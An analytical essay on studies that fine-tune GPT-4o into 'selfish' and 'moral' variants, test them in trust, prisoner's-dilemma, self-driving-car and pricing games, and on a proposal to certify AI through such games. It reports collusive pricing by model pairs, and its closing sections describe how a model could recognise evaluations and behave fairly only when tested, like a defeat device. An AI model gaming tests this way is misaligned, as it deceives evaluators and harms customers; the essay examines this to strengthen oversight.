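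Fine-tuning changed behaviour more than instructing the model did. When Lu and colleagues told the original GPT-4o to be purely self-interested, it still repaid in 97% of trust games and cooperated every time the other player had cooperated.

The fitting can go badly wrong. In the slides, the researchers trained the selfish model on only about 50 examples, and its estimated guilt parameter was about −43,000, with a standard error of about 305,000. This can happen when a model gives nearly the same answer every time, because ever more extreme parameters predict that answer equally well. The researchers still concluded that the training instilled distinct social preferences. The models' choices may well have been distinct, but these estimates cannot show what preferences produced them.

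### Safety tests and moral dilemmas

If fine-tuning had changed a general preference, the change should also appear in tasks very different from a prisoner's dilemma. Lu and colleagues tested the model on four standard safety tests. It improved most on StrongREJECT, in which harmful requests are disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Its score rose from 0.22 to 0.84, close to the 0.88 of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model with dedicated safety training. On a test of social bias, its accuracy on questions with a clear answer rose from 0.72 to 0.97. It also refused slightly fewer harmless requests, but was no better at avoiding false statements on a test of factual knowledge.

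These are surprisingly large gains from 400 examples of one game, and their cause is unclear. The policy paper attributes them to "Kantian fine-tuning", but the examples also taught the model to reason step by step in a fixed format. A model can also score well on StrongREJECT by answering disguised requests badly, because an unhelpful answer does no harm. Training another copy of GPT-4o on arithmetic problems in the same format would help show whether the moral content caused the gains.

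The moral dilemmas involved a self-driving car that must kill either its passengers or a group of pedestrians. GPT-4o and both fine-tuned models always answered that sacrificing a lone passenger to save ten pedestrians was the moral choice. About three quarters of people gave the same answer. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell the models' preferences apart because the models' answers were unanimous.

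In another set of questions, the respondent imagined being in each kind of car with a family member or a coworker, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy it.

| Kind of car and companion | People | GPT-4o | Selfish model | Moral model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the most lives, family member | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Saves the most lives, coworker | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |
| Protects its passengers, family member | 46 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
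| Protects its passengers, coworker | 41 | 21 | 1 | 2 |

Lu and colleagues interpret the selfish model's change from 20 to 88 as self-interest responding to higher personal stakes. But the buyer would die in both cases, and a purely selfish buyer would not care who else was in the car. Such a buyer would also want the car that protects its passengers, but the selfish model almost completely rejected it. The moral model's steady answers are closer to what we would expect from an impartial agent, though GPT-4o's answers were nearly as steady before any training.

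According to the policy paper, the moral model tracks human moral judgments more closely than the other two. This matches the slides, but the results in the February version give it little support. With a single passenger at risk, people rated the appropriateness of saving the most lives at about 75 out of 100 on average, GPT-4o rated it between 88 and 95, and the moral model rated it almost exactly 100.

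### Two models setting prices

In the last test, two copies of a model set prices for competing firms for 300 rounds. Each unit cost $1 to make, and the firm with the lower price sold more. If each firm maximised its own profit in a single round, both would charge $1.47. A monopolist that owned both would charge $1.93. The test used two prompts. One included a warning not to do anything that would undermine profits. The other included encouragement to explore and a statement that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds of three runs.

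| Pair | Warned to protect profits | Encouraged to explore |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4o | $1.84 | $1.53 |
| Two selfish models | $1.73 | $1.48 |
| Two moral models | $1.64 | $1.44 |

The moral models charged the least under both prompts, though each pair was run only three times. Lu and colleagues see this as consistent with a Kantian preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt. The policy paper reports that the moral type "resists stable collusion".

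The homo moralis formula predicts the opposite. Its universalisation term is the profit a firm would make if its rival charged the same price, which is highest at the monopoly price. The formula does not include customers. With κ at 0.5, the equilibrium price in a single round is about $1.71 for both firms. A homo moralis firm therefore has a reason to charge more than a selfish one, and no reason to go below $1.47. If the training caused the lower prices, it did so through something other than the preference in the formula. For instance, the model may have picked up a general idea of fairness from the moral language in its prompts.

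The policy paper and the slides both report that selfish models settled at the monopoly price and that GPT-4o sometimes went above it. In the February version, however, the selfish models stopped a little over halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and GPT-4o stayed below the monopoly price. A regulator would need to know which run to rely on, since the harm to customers is quite different.

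### An earlier test with repeated games

Wang and colleagues' 2017 proposal included a way to test a strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma without fitting a utility function. The test uses the strategy's score line, the line on which the two players' average scores lie as the opponent's behaviour varies. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that one player can choose such a line and enforce it whatever the other player does.

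Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Let m be the machine's average score and o its opponent's. An extortionate machine could enforce the line

m − 1 = 3(o − 1)

Whatever the opponent gains above the mutual-defection payoff of 1, the machine gains three times as much. A generous machine could instead enforce

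m − 3 = 3(o − 3)

When the scores fall below the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3, this machine's shortfall is three times its opponent's. The table shows the scores against two simple opponents, with the machine's score first.

| Opponent | Extortionate machine | Generous machine |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73, 1.91 | 3, 3 |
| Always defects | 1, 1 | 0.69, 2.23 |

Testing a machine against only one opponent can be misleading. An extortionate machine gets the same score as an opponent who always defects, so it looks fair. An evaluator therefore needs to vary the opponent to find the line that relates the two players' scores.

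The score line shows who benefits from the machine's strategy, but not its motive. A selfish machine might play generously because it expects extortion to drive its partners away. Many strategies do not produce a straight line, so the test cannot classify every machine.

### Certifying AI with economic games

In a policy paper, Chen and colleagues propose using economic games to certify AI systems before companies deploy them. The developer would give an independent evaluator controlled access to the model but would not have to publish its code or training data. The evaluator would have the model play games with varied payoffs, roles and descriptions, estimate its preferences, and check whether those preferences predict its behaviour in simulations of its intended job. For example, a trust game might test an AI that manages other people's money, and a repeated pricing game might test one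 that sets prices.

A certificate would cover one version of the model with particular instructions, tools and uses, and would expire if any of these changed. Developers who passed the tests and disclosed information about their training rewards would gain some legal protection. If the model later caused harm, courts would presume that the developer had not been negligent unless the claimant showed otherwise. A stricter version would require insurance for high-impact systems, which would give insurers a reason to demand certification.

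One strength of the proposal is that outsiders can repeat a behavioural test to see how a system trades fairness against profit, which they cannot learn from a written principle such as "be fair". Tying the certificate to exact instructions also makes sense, because a change of wording can move a model's cooperation rate from 2% to 95%.

The evidence that games predict behaviour elsewhere is far too weak to support a legal presumption. Chen and colleagues insist that a behavioural profile must predict more than the games used to estimate it. So far, the selfish model has not acted selfishly in trust games or car purchases, and the moral model's prices don't match its formula. Until the tests can predict the relevant harms, certification could protect a developer from liability without protecting other people from those harms.

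Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a good result in each domain. Two firms setting prices face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping prices high at their customers' expense. GPT-4o was both the most cooperative model in the prisoner's dilemma and the most collusive in the market. Chen and colleagues accept that different uses may need different standards, so a single score for cooperativeness would not be useful.

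A model that recognises the tests could undermine the scheme. The standard games have appeared in thousands of published papers, and a firm could add software that detects them and plays fairly. Chen and colleagues suggest that evaluators draw from a huge number of payoffs, descriptions and settings, so that nobody could memorise the answers. They also suggest looking for "fair" play that never responds to the payoffs; GPT-4o's play hardly responded to them. The law would treat deliberate evasion like a defeat device, the software that some carmakers used to cheat emissions tests.

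These safeguards would catch a crude cheat, but a firm could build a better one using Lu and colleagues' training method. With 400 examples, that method taught GPT-4o to calculate its answers from the payoffs, at least in the game it trained on. The firm could train its model the same way on whatever utility formula the evaluators favour. The model would then respond sensibly to payoffs it had never seen, but might still behave quite differently in deployment. The comparison with defeat devices also implies that someone intended to cheat, whereas a model could learn to recognise tests during training without its developer planning it.

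Changing the setting makes a test harder for the model to recognise than changing the numbers does. An evaluator could give the model an ordinary task, such as answering a supplier's emails, with the same payoffs as a trust game but none of the usual vocabulary. If the model repays trust in the labelled game but exploits it in the emails, the evaluator should rely on the email result. A capable model may still recognise the test, so a regulator would also need records of what certified systems do when handling real customers and real money.
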